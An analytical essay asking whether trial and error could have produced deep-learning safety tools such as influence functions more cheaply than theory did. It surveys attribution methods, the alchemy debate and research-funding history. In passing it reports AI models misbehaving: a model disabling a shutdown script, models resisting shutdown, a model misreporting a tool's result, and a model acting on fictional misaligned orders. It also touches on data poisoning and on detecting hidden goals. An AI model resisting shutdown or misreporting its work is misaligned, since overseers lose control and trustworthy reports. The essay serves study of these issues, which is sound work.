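# Whether Trial and Error Could Have Produced Deep Learning Theory's Safety Tools More Cheaply

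## The tools in question and the mathematics needed to follow them

Several tools for studying neural networks and forecasting how larger ones will behave came out of mathematics. Influence functions estimate which training examples shaped a model's behaviour. Integrated gradients score the parts of an input by how much they contributed to an output. The learning coefficient describes the region of possible settings where a network has settled during training. Some methods for building larger models rely on calculations about infinitely wide networks. All of these are by-products of theoretical work that has not produced a complete theory of deep learning.

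The question is whether the theoretical work was a good way to get these safety tools. Researchers could instead have tried many candidate methods and kept those that scored well. They might have arrived at the same tools, or others just as good, with less of their time and less computing.

A case from 2025 shows what these tools are for. While testing an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found that the model sometimes wrote as if it had orders to dismiss concerns about animal welfare and put the interests of a firm named Jones Foods first. The prompt contained no such orders. Jones Foods is a fictional company from an earlier paper on misaligned AI. About 150,000 released transcripts of that paper's experiments were in the new model's pretraining data (the general text a model first trains on), without the prompts that explained the fiction. In the model's system card, the safety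 report that accompanies a release, Anthropic wrote that it believed these transcripts caused the behaviour. Further training removed most of it, but Anthropic could no longer reliably use evaluations related to the paper on that model. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported occasional similar output from an early snapshot, though this model mentioned the fictitious orders and then declined to follow them.

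An investigator who has seen the behaviour may want to find the documents that caused it. In this case a text search would probably work, because "Jones Foods" is a rare string. A more direct test would be to retrain the model without the suspected documents and see whether the behaviour goes away. For a large model, the investigator would have to pay for another pretraining run to test each new suspicion. The investigator can instead use an influence function, a formula from the statistics of the 1970s, to estimate the result of retraining from the model's derivatives.

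Often there is no rare string to search for. In emergent misalignment, developers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, and the model begins to misbehave on unrelated subjects. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) tested whether all the bad examples contribute equally by removing part of the data and retraining. Removing the examples that WildGuard, a classifier that rates text for harm, scored as most harmful did not significantly change the rate of misalignment. But when the researchers trained on only a small share of the data, chosen by either WildGuard or influence functions, the model gave more misaligned answers. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports a clearer result for attribution scores: removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the bad trait, and retraining on those examples alone made it worse. An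 investigator who only reads the data may therefore pick the wrong examples, because the ones that look most harmful need not contribute most to the misbehavior.

BM25 is a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out that it beats gradient-based attribution on some benchmarks and loses to it on others, so it is not settled which method to use.

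### How a network trains

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists what one must specify to train a network: an architecture (the form of the function), data, a task and a learning rule. The task takes the form of a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on the data. A language model's loss is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next.

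The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. It shows which way to nudge every parameter so that the loss falls. The simplest learning rule, gradient descent, repeats one step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the parameters after $t$ steps, $\nabla L$ for the gradient of the loss $L$, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting chosen before training. Other hyperparameters include the batch size (how many examples go into each step) and the width of the network's layers. A checkpoint, or snapshot, is a saved copy of the parameters at one point in training.

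If the steps go well, the parameters approach a minimum, a point from which no small change lowers the loss. Many derivations assume that training reaches a minimum. Engineers usually stop training large models earlier, so a formula that is exact under this assumption can be only approximate in practice.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, and what is left to measure is curvature. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss, with an entry for every pair of parameters, and it describes how the loss curves around the current parameters. With a single parameter $w$ it is one number, $h$, and near a minimum $w^*$ the loss looks like a bowl:

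$$L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}h\,(w-w^*)^2$$

Giving one training example slightly more weight adds a small extra slope $g$ to the loss, which moves the bottom of the bowl by $-g/h$. The shallower the bowl, the further it moves. With many parameters, dividing by $h$ becomes inverting the Hessian. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* covers models of up to 52 billion parameters. The full Hessian of a model that size would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, so the paper uses an approximation. The loss may also be flat in some directions, in which case inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero. The usual remedy is damping, which means adding a positive constant to the Hessian, or to its approximation, before inverting.

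A function can have zero curvature at its minimum without being flat there. The functions $w^2$ and $w^4$ both have their minimum at zero, but the second derivative there is 2 for $w^2$ and 0 for $w^4$, so the Hessian alone cannot distinguish $w^4$ from a flat function. The range of $w$ on which the loss stays below some tolerance does distinguish them, because it shrinks at different rates as the tolerance is reduced. If the tolerance becomes 10,000 times smaller, the range becomes 100 times narrower for $w^2$ and only 10 times narrower for $w^4$, while for a flat function at zero loss it doesn't change. The learning coefficient is based on this kind of comparison.

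A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. Kernel methods predict the answer for a new input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. The kernel and the training data determine the fitted model, which makes these methods tractable, and Simon and colleagues count them among the field's main solvable models. They matter for neural networks because a very wide network behaves like a kernel method under conditions in which training hardly changes its internal features. The corresponding kernel, called the neural tangent kernel, is computed from the network's gradients.

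A power law is a relation of the form $y = a\,x^{-b}$. Multiplying $x$ by ten changes $y$ by the same factor whatever the value of $x$. If loss followed a power law in computing with an exponent $b$ of 0.05 (an invented figure), each tenfold increase in computing would cut the loss by about 11 per cent. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, which makes it tempting to extend the line beyond the data.

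### What goes into each tool, and what comes out

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, covers data attribution, input attribution and the local learning coefficient. Scaling extrapolation comes instead from the planning of large training runs.

**Data attribution** starts from a trained model, its training data and a behaviour of interest, such as one answer to one prompt. It gives every training example a score that estimates how the behaviour would change if someone removed that example or changed its weight. The claimed safety use is tracing bad behaviour to its source, as in the Jones Foods case, and then filtering the data. Anthropic, in its post on influence functions, described the approach as top-down, working from a model's observable behaviour to what lies beneath it, and saw an advantage in being able to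 study things like role-playing that arise only in large models. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), proposes a more ambitious use, with models of training that predict how sensitive a network's weights (its parameters) are to its data. Ideally, developers could then prevent collusion and adversarial failures during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards.

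**Feature attribution** scores each pixel or word of a single input by how much it contributed to a model's output. A doctor might use it to check whether a diagnosis rests on the tumour in a scan or on the hospital's label in the corner, and safety researchers want to check the basis of a model's decisions in the same way. A related method, the attribution graph, also traces influence through a network's internal features. Anthropic used one when Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result. The correct answer to a problem was 491, but the tool returned 492, and the model wrote that it had returned 491. The graph traced the 491 to an answer the model had already computed while reading the question, which was evidence against an intention to deceive. However, the episode was not wholly benign, because internal features associated with deception became active just after the model gave the number.

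**The learning coefficient** measures how fast the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the tolerance on the loss shrinks. It extends the comparison of $w^2$ with $w^4$ to billions of dimensions. Researchers use the loss and some data to estimate it near one checkpoint at a time, and call the result the local learning coefficient, or LLC. A change in the LLC between checkpoints may mark a change in how the network solves its task, even where the loss curve looks smooth. Researchers hope such changes can give early warning of safety problems. AISI lists as an open problem whether LLCs measured during pretraining or fine-tuning can predict later jumps in capability or sudden changes in honesty.

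**Scaling extrapolation** uses the losses of several small models to forecast the loss of a large, untrained one. The forecast comes from a scaling law, a fitted formula, usually a power law, that relates loss to model size, data or compute. Engineers also transfer hyperparameters between model sizes. They tune the learning rate on a small model and convert it for a large one with a rule such as μP (maximal update parametrization), which theorists derived for networks of infinite width. For safety, people would like to forecast harmful behavior as well as loss. AISI asks whether one could define a measurable indicator that a model is concealing a goal of its own, and whether simple scaling laws could then predict the model size at which the indicator spikes. It knew of no prior work on the question.

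### Theory, and search without it

In this report, theory means a derivation, which is a calculation that leads from stated assumptions to a formula, a number or a rule. For example, a limit on the learning rate follows from assuming that the loss is exactly the one-parameter bowl above. Each step of gradient descent then multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1 - \eta h$. If $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, that factor is below $-1$, so each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last and training diverges. The learning rate therefore has to stay under $2/h$.

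An engineer can also find a good learning rate without knowing any of this, by training with ten different values and keeping the one that gives the lowest loss. This is an example of theory-free search, which means finding a method by trying candidates and keeping what scores well, with no derivation guiding the choice. A theory-derived tool is one whose central formula or rule came from a derivation, even if people tuned it heavily afterwards.

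Most real work mixes derivation with trial and error. The bowl calculation gives the right threshold for the curvature, $2/\eta$, but wrongly predicts that training will blow up beyond it. Simon and colleagues describe experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, in which the largest curvature of the loss climbs during training to about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there. Training survives because the loss of a real network is not a perfect bowl. Theorists explained why the curvature settles there only after it had been measured, and they needed third derivatives to do it. Engineers also have a rule of thumb that they should double the learning rate when they double the batch size, and theorists can derive it from a differential equation that approximates training. Influence functions start from a derived formula, but somebody then has to choose a damping constant.

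In an April 2026 paper, Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is on its way. They concede that people still train networks by methods "discovered largely through trial and error", and whether theory has been worth the effort is disputed. They think theory is already useful in scaling laws, mathematical prescriptions for scaling hyperparameters, data attribution based on the neural tangent kernel, and some optimizers (refined versions of gradient descent).

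Simon and colleagues' list counts more than derivations from stated assumptions as theory. They describe the scaling laws as empirical and add that no existing framework can robustly predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings. A laboratory that extends a curve fitted to its small models therefore relies on measurement for the slope, the part that matters most. Hyperparameter scaling and kernel-based attribution do start from derivations, although they grant that the infinite-width theory behind μP, the hyperparameter scaling rule, does not fully explain how well it works in networks of ordinary size.

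## The argument that trial and error would have been cheaper, and how to test it

Simon and colleagues concede that people found most of deep learning's methods by trial and error. Perhaps people could have found its safety tools the same way, with fewer resources than theory required. The argument for this has four premises.

1. *Tuning.* The working form of each tool owes more to adjustment than to derivation.
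2. *Reachability.* That form lay in a space of candidates that a search could have covered at bearable cost.
3. *Recognition.* The searchers could have known a good tool when they had it, without a standard that came from theory.
4. *Chargeability.* The cost of the theory belongs on the tool's bill.

Reachability and recognition together imply that a search would have ended with a usable tool at an affordable cost. Chargeability makes the actual route look expensive, because it counts the years mathematicians spent on the theory. Tuning answers the reply that the theory cost a lot but left little to do afterwards. If engineers had to do most of the work by adjustment anyway, the theory didn't save them much. Even so, the premises don't quite show that trial and error would have been cheaper, since an affordable cost can still be higher than the alternative. The comparison requires at least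 rough figures for both routes.

A defender of theory doesn't have to reject all four premises. If trial and error could not have reached the tools, or researchers would not have recognized them, it would not have produced them. If the cost of developing the theory should not be charged to the tools, only the cost of adapting it has to be compared with the cost of a search. The premise about tuning matters less than it seems to, because a tool derived entirely from theory could still have cost more than finding it by search.

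To test how much a tool depends on tuning, one can take the version people use, undo their adjustments one at a time, and measure how much worse it performs. Counting the adjustable constants would be misleading, because a derivation may supply a family of formulas and leave only one constant to choose, as influence functions leave the damping constant. That choice can greatly affect the results even if it takes only an afternoon to make.

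A heavily tuned tool may still have a formula that nobody could have found by blind search. In an invented example, an engineer tries ten values for each of three settings, which takes at most 1,000 trials. If the formula has eight steps, and each step could be any of 20 operations, there are 25.6 billion possible formulas. Real searchers start from methods that partly work and keep whatever raises the score, so this count overstates the difficulty they face, perhaps enormously. A search that somebody actually ran, or a rival tool developed without theory that performs as well as the derived one, is better evidence.

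To recognize a good tool without the theory, a searcher needs a test that doesn't rely on it. Data attribution has one, at least in principle, which is retraining the model without a given example. A searcher could score any formula against that test, even one with no justification. The learning coefficient is harder to test this way because the theory defines the quantity that an estimate should match.

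### The quarrel over alchemy

In 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, compared current machine learning to alchemy in an award talk at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called this insulting and wrong. He argued that in the history of technology, the invention has almost always come before the theory: the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the airplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory, and the computer before computer science. He attributed this to theorists' tendency, when left to themselves, to study simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance.

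That would explain why theory tends to arrive late. It doesn't show how much the artifacts cost or how many people failed to build one. The order also depends on which theory one pairs with which artifact. Radio came before information theory, but James Clerk Maxwell had predicted electromagnetic waves from his equations about twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced them in a laboratory. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine on paper in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one.

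In most of these cases success was also easy to see. An engine that pumps the same water with less coal is better, and an airplane that stays up works. But a method that ranks the wrong training documents first still produces an orderly ranking, so its error is hard to see. LeCun's examples are therefore decent evidence that trial and error can reach a working method, but rather poor evidence that people would recognize it, at least for safety tools.

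LeCun also blames excessive respect for theory for the field's abandonment of neural networks for more than ten years. They worked well in many situations, he says, but nobody could guarantee that training them would converge. Researchers turned instead to methods with proofs, which he compares to looking under a street light for keys dropped somewhere else. If he is right, requiring theoretical guarantees can make people reject good tools, and theory is partly responsible for those lost years. He didn't oppose theory itself. He had organized workshops to bring mathematicians and deep learning researchers together, and he told Rahimi to work on the theory himself.

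In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi conceded that alchemical approaches are important and "speed us up", and that mathematics for its own sake wouldn't help. But he saw a problem with teaching. A few people develop a feel for building networks by running huge numbers of experiments, and newcomers can't learn it from them because the experts discuss whole models rather than small building blocks. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that people could pass on. If an intuition stays in one expert's head, every other researcher has to repeat the experiments to develop it.

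In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and his co-author Benjamin Recht explained that by rigour they mainly meant better empiricism. They objected to an empiricism that had shrunk to beating benchmarks, or "trying things until they work", and wanted controlled experiments like those physicists run to explain a complex system. Varying one thing at a time to find out why a method works is a third route, distinct from both derivation and just keeping what scores well, and the argument for trial and error tends to overlook it.

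The addendum also contains a warning about the hidden costs of search. Practitioners adjust their architectures until the usual optimizers can fit them. A better optimizer, one that lowers the training error faster, can then do worse on new data, because people had selected those architectures to suit the old one. A safety tool that somebody found by search could have the same defect. If it works only alongside the settings in use when people chose it, they'll have to search again whenever those settings change, and the price of the empirical route is then the price of all those searches. (Derived tools break too, when their assumptions fail, but a derivation at least lists the assumptions.)

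### Simple methods first

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, announced that it had changed its approach. It now recommends what it calls method minimalism, in which researchers pick a proxy task, a measurable problem that stands in for the real goal, and try the simplest methods on it first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning. They turn to more complex methods only when those fail.

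In the team's example, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solve a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's reasoning, guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence. After that it always complied. The investigation used no theory and took very little effort. The fix may not be general, since another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction.

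The same team's earlier work is weaker evidence that researchers can recognize whether a method is useful. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many components, few of them active at once, in the hope that people can interpret each component. The researchers improved their score for how faithfully the components reproduced the original activity at a given level of sparsity, but later concluded that they had learned little from it about whether the method was useful. They learned more from proxy tasks. For instance, they had predicted that classifiers built from sparse autoencoders would perform better on unfamiliar data, and this mostly turned out to be false.

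So skilled experimenters with plenty of computing power spent months on a poor score, but they discovered the mistake through further experiments, not theory. I would count this as qualified support for recognition. People can find a workable standard empirically, but any estimate of how long that takes has to include the time they spend on bad ones.

One critic of the announcement objected that asking how every project will be useful steers people away from important science. Newton, for example, could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics, especially before he had developed it. A defender answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, incremental work. The DeepMind team had already granted that basic science might have a heavier tail, with a few unpredictable discoveries accounting for much of its value. The team wanted some of the field to keep pursuing basic science,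 but thought researchers do too much of it because they enjoy it. It also said it would welcome a complex method from singular learning theory, the source of the learning coefficient, if the method verifiably worked.

If the value of theory does lie in a few large successes, comparing the cost of one tool with the cost of one theory can mislead in either direction. A fair comparison would include the cost of the theories that never led to a tool and the benefits of whatever else the successful ones made possible.

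### Whether safety is a special case

Jesse Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, uses the steam engine to argue for theory. By the early 1800s, tinkering had made engines steadily more efficient. In 1817 a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. He says a parliamentary committee responded with practical advice (wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves, pressure tests) and also asked for research into the trends that engineers were exploiting. Thermodynamics and the kinetic theory of gases followed some decades later. He thinks AI has reached a similar point, because it has guardrails that resemble safety valves, tests of dangerous capabilities that resemble pressure tests, and scaling laws that nobody can yet explain.

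People had the safety tools in this story (valves, better iron and pressure tests) before they had thermodynamics, which favours the empirical route. Hoogland's case for theory concerns what happens later, when engineers push a system into conditions nobody has met before. Two models can behave identically on their training data but differ once deployed, because one only pretended to share its developers' aims. Trial and error needs failures to learn from. If the first clear failure of this kind would be a catastrophe, searchers can't use it to score their detectors, so Hoogland is in effect denying that they could recognise a detector that works.

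This argument seems right about deception by a future system but much less relevant to tools that people can check today. It also requires theory to be more reliable than experiment in the new conditions, which isn't guaranteed. Hoogland acknowledges that his approach replaces the real training process with an idealized Bayesian one, in which data gradually shift probability between possible parameter settings. Researchers must then check the predictions on real networks.

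Simon and colleagues accept much of LeCun's history. They agree that steam engines came before thermodynamics and that people developed airplanes partly by trial and error, but they stress that thermodynamics went on to explain far more than engines and that aerodynamics led to better aircraft. One objection is that decades of work have produced no theory of deep learning. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that many more people now work on the problem, and that major sciences have usually taken decades. Another objection is that large language models are too complicated. They reply that "local theories" of small pieces can be useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole.

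That last reply is about by-products, and it casts doubt on tuning. It doesn't settle the question of cost, because a critic can agree that the tools are useful and still think them too expensive. Two other points in the paper bear more directly on cost. First, identifying the right basic objects lets people ask better applied questions, as the discovery of atoms did. If so, people searching without theory may be looking through the wrong candidates, and reachability fails. Second, researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value in a network, which makes experiments unusually easy to run. The paper offers this as a reason to expect a theory, but it lowers the cost of trial and error just as much.

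They also consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people understand it. Part of their answer is that human overseers will need a theory they can understand, unless they trust AI systems to police themselves. Any comparison of finished tools leaves out this benefit. Someone who values it could accept all four premises and still want to pursue the theory.

### Counting where inventions came from

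In the 1960s two American agencies tried to measure how much technology owes to undirected science, and they got very different answers. For Project Hindsight, the Department of Defense had teams of specialists examine 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment. According to the final report, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), each team compared a system with a predecessor that met roughly the same need, listed the new science and technology, and traced it back to "events". An event was a novel idea together with the work that examined or tested it. The teams had about three months for each system and identified 710 events in all.

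Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson published the results in *Science* in 1967. They classed 91 per cent of the events as technology and 9 per cent as science. Only 0.3 per cent, or about two events, came from undirected science, which is research meant to extend knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem.

The rival study was the National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It examined five innovations: magnetic ferrites (compounds used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique). It classed about 70 per cent of the events behind them as non-mission research, roughly equivalent to undirected science, and concluded that such research had provided the origins of all five.

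Part of the difference comes from the time window. Hindsight's teams considered only contributions made after the Second World War, while the TRACES investigators went back as far as the 1850s. They began the history of ferrites, for example, with crystal chemistry in 1895. The TRACES data allow a rough check on how much this matters. Twenty years before an innovation, about 70 per cent of its non-mission events had already happened, against 38 per cent of its mission-oriented ones. Of every 100 events, 70 were non-mission, and 21 of those would remain if everything older than twenty years were excluded. If the other 30 followed the timing of mission-oriented research, about 19 of them would remain. The non-mission share would then fall from 70 per cent to a little over half, a big drop but still far above Hindsight's 0.3 per cent.

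The choice of cases must account for much of the rest. Hindsight's teams compared each weapon with a predecessor, so they didn't count anything that both relied on. The Minuteman II missile, for example, relied on the same physics of rocket flight as the Minuteman I, so they never counted that physics as an event. The TRACES investigators picked new inventions and stopped counting at the point of innovation, which left out the engineering that improved them afterwards. They also had looser rules for classifying events by type of research. Counting also gives every event the same weight, including the creation of the transistor, one of the few that Hindsight's teams credited to basic science.

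Each agency's findings suited it. The Defense Department found that the defence sector had funded 95 per cent of the events, and the science foundation found that the kind of research it supports lay behind everything. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, calls the foundation's studies very unscientific and says it used them to discredit Hindsight's results in advance. But Hindsight is also weak evidence against basic science. The Defense Department admitted in its final report that the study did not examine the role of basic science, and Sherwin and Isenson wrote that their results did not call into question the value of basic science over 50 years or more.

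Zachary Pirtle and Jared Moore compared the two projects in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) and regard the findings as complementary. Basic science may matter a great deal to the first version of a technology and rather little to later improvements. The same could easily be true of a tool for neural networks. If one starts counting when engineers first applied influence functions to networks, most of the events will be engineering, but starting in the 1970s adds the formula itself to the list.

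### Independent discovery as evidence

Even a complete history of this kind can't establish that people would have failed to develop a tool without one of the steps that led to it. Independent discoveries are more informative. In the 1840s Robert Mayer, a German physician, used existing measurements of the heat capacity of air to calculate how much mechanical work corresponds to a given amount of heat. James Joule independently measured the same quantity by experiment, most famously with falling weights that turned paddles in water. His work shows that experiment could reach this result without Mayer's calculation.

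Two independent discoveries of a method help test this argument only if the discoverers took different routes. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, which is good evidence that other mathematicians could have invented it, but not that anyone could have found it by trying formulas at random. If one group derives a method and another finds it by trial and error, that is direct evidence that the method can be found that way, and the second group's expenses give an estimate of the cost.

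It is often doubtful, though, whether a second discovery was independent. A searcher who has read the theoretical paper has a head start, and even one who has only heard that a method works knows that it is worth looking for one. The absence of a second discovery is weak evidence against the argument, because people have little reason to search for a method that is already public. A different method found by trial and error can also support the argument if it does the same job as well, because searchers then didn't need to find the original.

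### Adding up the costs

Let $T$ be the cost of developing a theory, $c$ the share of that cost charged to one tool, $A$ the cost of adapting the theory into a working tool, and $S$ the cost of finding an equally good tool by search. Search is the cheaper route when

$$S < cT + A$$

Suppose, with wholly invented numbers, that the theory took 100 person-years, the adaptation 10, and that a search would have taken 25.

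| Share of theory charged | Theory route (person-years) | Search route (person-years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 25 |
| 5% | 15 | 25 |
| 15% | 25 | 25 |
| 30% | 40 | 25 |
| 100% | 110 | 25 |

Theory is the cheaper route if 5 per cent of its cost is charged to the tool, and trial and error is cheaper if 30 per cent is. The two cost the same at 15 per cent. The tool's history is the same in every row, so two people could agree on all of it and still disagree about which route was cheaper, because they charge different shares.

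The right share of the theory's cost to assign to a tool depends on the question. Much of the mathematics is old and was developed for other purposes. The statisticians who worked out influence functions in the 1970s weren't trying to explain language models, and they would presumably have done the work anyway. Somebody who wants a tool today can use their formula without funding that research again, so the share is zero and only the cost of adapting the formula counts. A historian who wants to know what the tool cost society might include a small share, in proportion to the tool's importance among all the uses of the theory.

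The comparison should leave out mathematics that both routes rely on. Sherwin and Isenson suggested that undirected science mostly enters technology as established general theory, or through handbooks, textbooks and university courses. Searchers have taken those courses too, and they use calculus every time they train a network by gradient descent, so it would be unfair to count calculus against the theory route alone. $T$ should include only the theory that searchers could have done without.

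A funder considering a new theory purely as a source of safety tools should count all 100 person-years of work on the theory, because none of it has been done yet. For one tool, theory would take 110 person-years and trial and error would take 25. If the theory leads to several tools, and each needs its own adaptation and would otherwise need its own search, theory takes less work once there are seven tools, at 170 person-years against 175. The funder doesn't know in advance how many tools there will be, and there could be none.

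The search figure is also uncertain. If only half of all searches succeed, and the searchers can tell which, a success takes an average of 50 person-years and the break-even share rises from 15 to 40 per cent. If they can't tell, this calculation fails, because 25 person-years of work may produce a tool that misleads the people who rely on it. The figure should also include computing. A search that retrains a large model to score every candidate could cost far more in hardware than in salaries, while automating the search might save much of the researchers' time.

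So a cheap success in the past is a poor argument for funding new theory now. Influence functions may have been cheap for AI researchers because statisticians had already done the work, but nobody has yet done that work for a new theory.

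## Influence functions: from robust statistics to language models

The statisticians who developed influence functions in the 1970s were working on several different problems. Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, wanted better error bars. The jackknife is a method for estimating a statistic's variance and reducing its bias. It recomputes the statistic with each observation left out in turn, then combines the results. Leaving out an observation gives it a weight of zero. Jaeckel instead reduced its weight slightly and took the limit as the reduction went to zero, which replaces each recomputation with a derivative.

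*The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) used essentially the same derivative to study robustness, which is how well an estimate withstands bad data. An observation's influence on the mean grows in proportion to its distance from the mean, so a single typing error can shift the mean by any amount, but its influence on the median is bounded. Huber's *The 1972 Wald Lecture Robust Statistics* had already listed the influence curve and the jackknife among the field's basic heuristic tools.

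Dennis Cook wanted to know which cases in a regression determined the fitted line. In 1977 he proposed deleting one case at a time and measuring how much the fit changed. He didn't need much of the robustness theory for this. The influence curve depends on the true distribution behind the data, and Cook (1986) wrote that for such diagnostics it "may be more of a hindrance than a help".

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method into deep learning. They used it to explain predictions, find mislabelled training examples and design data-poisoning attacks, which alter training data to make a model fail.

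### Deriving the formula

Suppose training minimizes the average loss $J(\theta)$ over $n$ examples, and call the minimum $\theta^*$. Now give one example $z$ some extra weight $\epsilon$. The parameters move to a new optimum $\theta(\epsilon)$, which minimizes

$$J(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$$

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

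This holds for every small $\epsilon$, which means that the left-hand side doesn't change as $\epsilon$ changes. Differentiating it and setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\theta^*) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of $J$. An investigator usually cares about some behaviour $f(\theta)$, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, more than about the parameters themselves. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

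$$\frac{df}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

The score is therefore a gradient times an inverse Hessian times another gradient. To estimate the effect of removing the example, one sets $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$, which cancels the example's weight in the average. The product of $\nabla f$ and $H^{-1}$ doesn't depend on the training example, so an investigator can compute it once for each behaviour and then needs only one more gradient and one dot product per example.

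The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 makes a simple test. It is 4, the value of $\theta$ that minimizes the average of $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$. The gradient for the observation 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$, and the Hessian is 1, so $d\theta/d\epsilon$ is 6. Multiplying by $-1/4$ gives an estimated change of $-1.5$ from removing the 10. The actual change is $-2$, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

The estimate falls short because removing an observation also removes its curvature. The exact change is $6\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, and the first-order formula leaves out the denominator, which is 3/4 when $\epsilon$ is $-1/4$. Since this factor is the same for all four observations, the estimates still rank them correctly. With 1,000 observations the factor would be 0.999. Linear regression has a similar exact correction, but its factor is smaller for observations with unusual inputs, so the first-order formula underestimates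 their effect the most.

### Three assumptions that networks break

The derivation assumes that the loss has a unique minimum, that the Hessian there is positive definite (the loss curves upward in every direction), and that training has reached that minimum. All three assumptions hold for logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters if it is trained to convergence. They generally fail for neural networks.

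When a network has more parameters than training examples, its training loss typically has many minima. Which one the network reaches depends on its random starting parameters and the details of training. Retraining from scratch without one example may lead to a different minimum, but the formula only describes how the current minimum shifts.

The Hessian has no inverse when the loss is flat in some directions. It may also have negative eigenvalues, meaning the loss curves downward in some directions. An inverse may then exist, but the derivation of influence functions no longer applies, and the standard iterative methods for computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product may not converge.

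When engineers stop training early, the gradient isn't zero at the final parameters. If they then remove an example and resume training, much of the change in the parameters comes from the extra training rather than the missing example.

### The dispute over fragility

Koh and Liang showed that their estimates could match retraining in a convolutional image classifier with only 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how far this result extended. They picked a test example, removed the training examples with the highest influence on it one at a time, and each time trained the network further from its existing parameters. They compared the estimated and actual changes in loss by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

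They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian. The correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Weight decay adds a constant to the curvature in every direction, which brings the loss closer to the bowl shape that the derivation assumes. When they widened the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56. It also fell in deeper networks.

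The next table gives their results for larger image classifiers, trained with weight decay on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). In each case, the test example is the one with the highest loss.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
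| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The correlations fall with depth on both datasets, but they also depend heavily on the test example. For a test example of median loss, LeNet's correlation on MNIST was 0.29 rather than 0.51. Weight decay didn't always help either. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 scored 0.69 without it.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both of the test images Basu and colleagues tried. But the retraining results were unreliable. When the researchers trained the network for two more passes over the full dataset, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.68. A change of that size could easily hide the effect of removing a single training image.

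Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argued that the validation procedure might cause the apparent fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width. They also showed two networks with the same Spearman correlation, about 0.85, although the estimated changes were close to the true ones (up to scale) in one network and far off in the other. When they tracked the test loss during retraining, it settled smoothly on Iris but jumped around on MNIST, which suggested that the MNIST network had left its original minimum.

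These are good criticisms of the test, but they do little to support the use of influence functions. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Epifano and colleagues saw the correlation fall sharply in larger networks, as Basu and colleagues had. They concluded that there was no evidence that the explanations were inaccurate, but if the test is invalid, it can't provide evidence that they are accurate either.

### Making the formula computable

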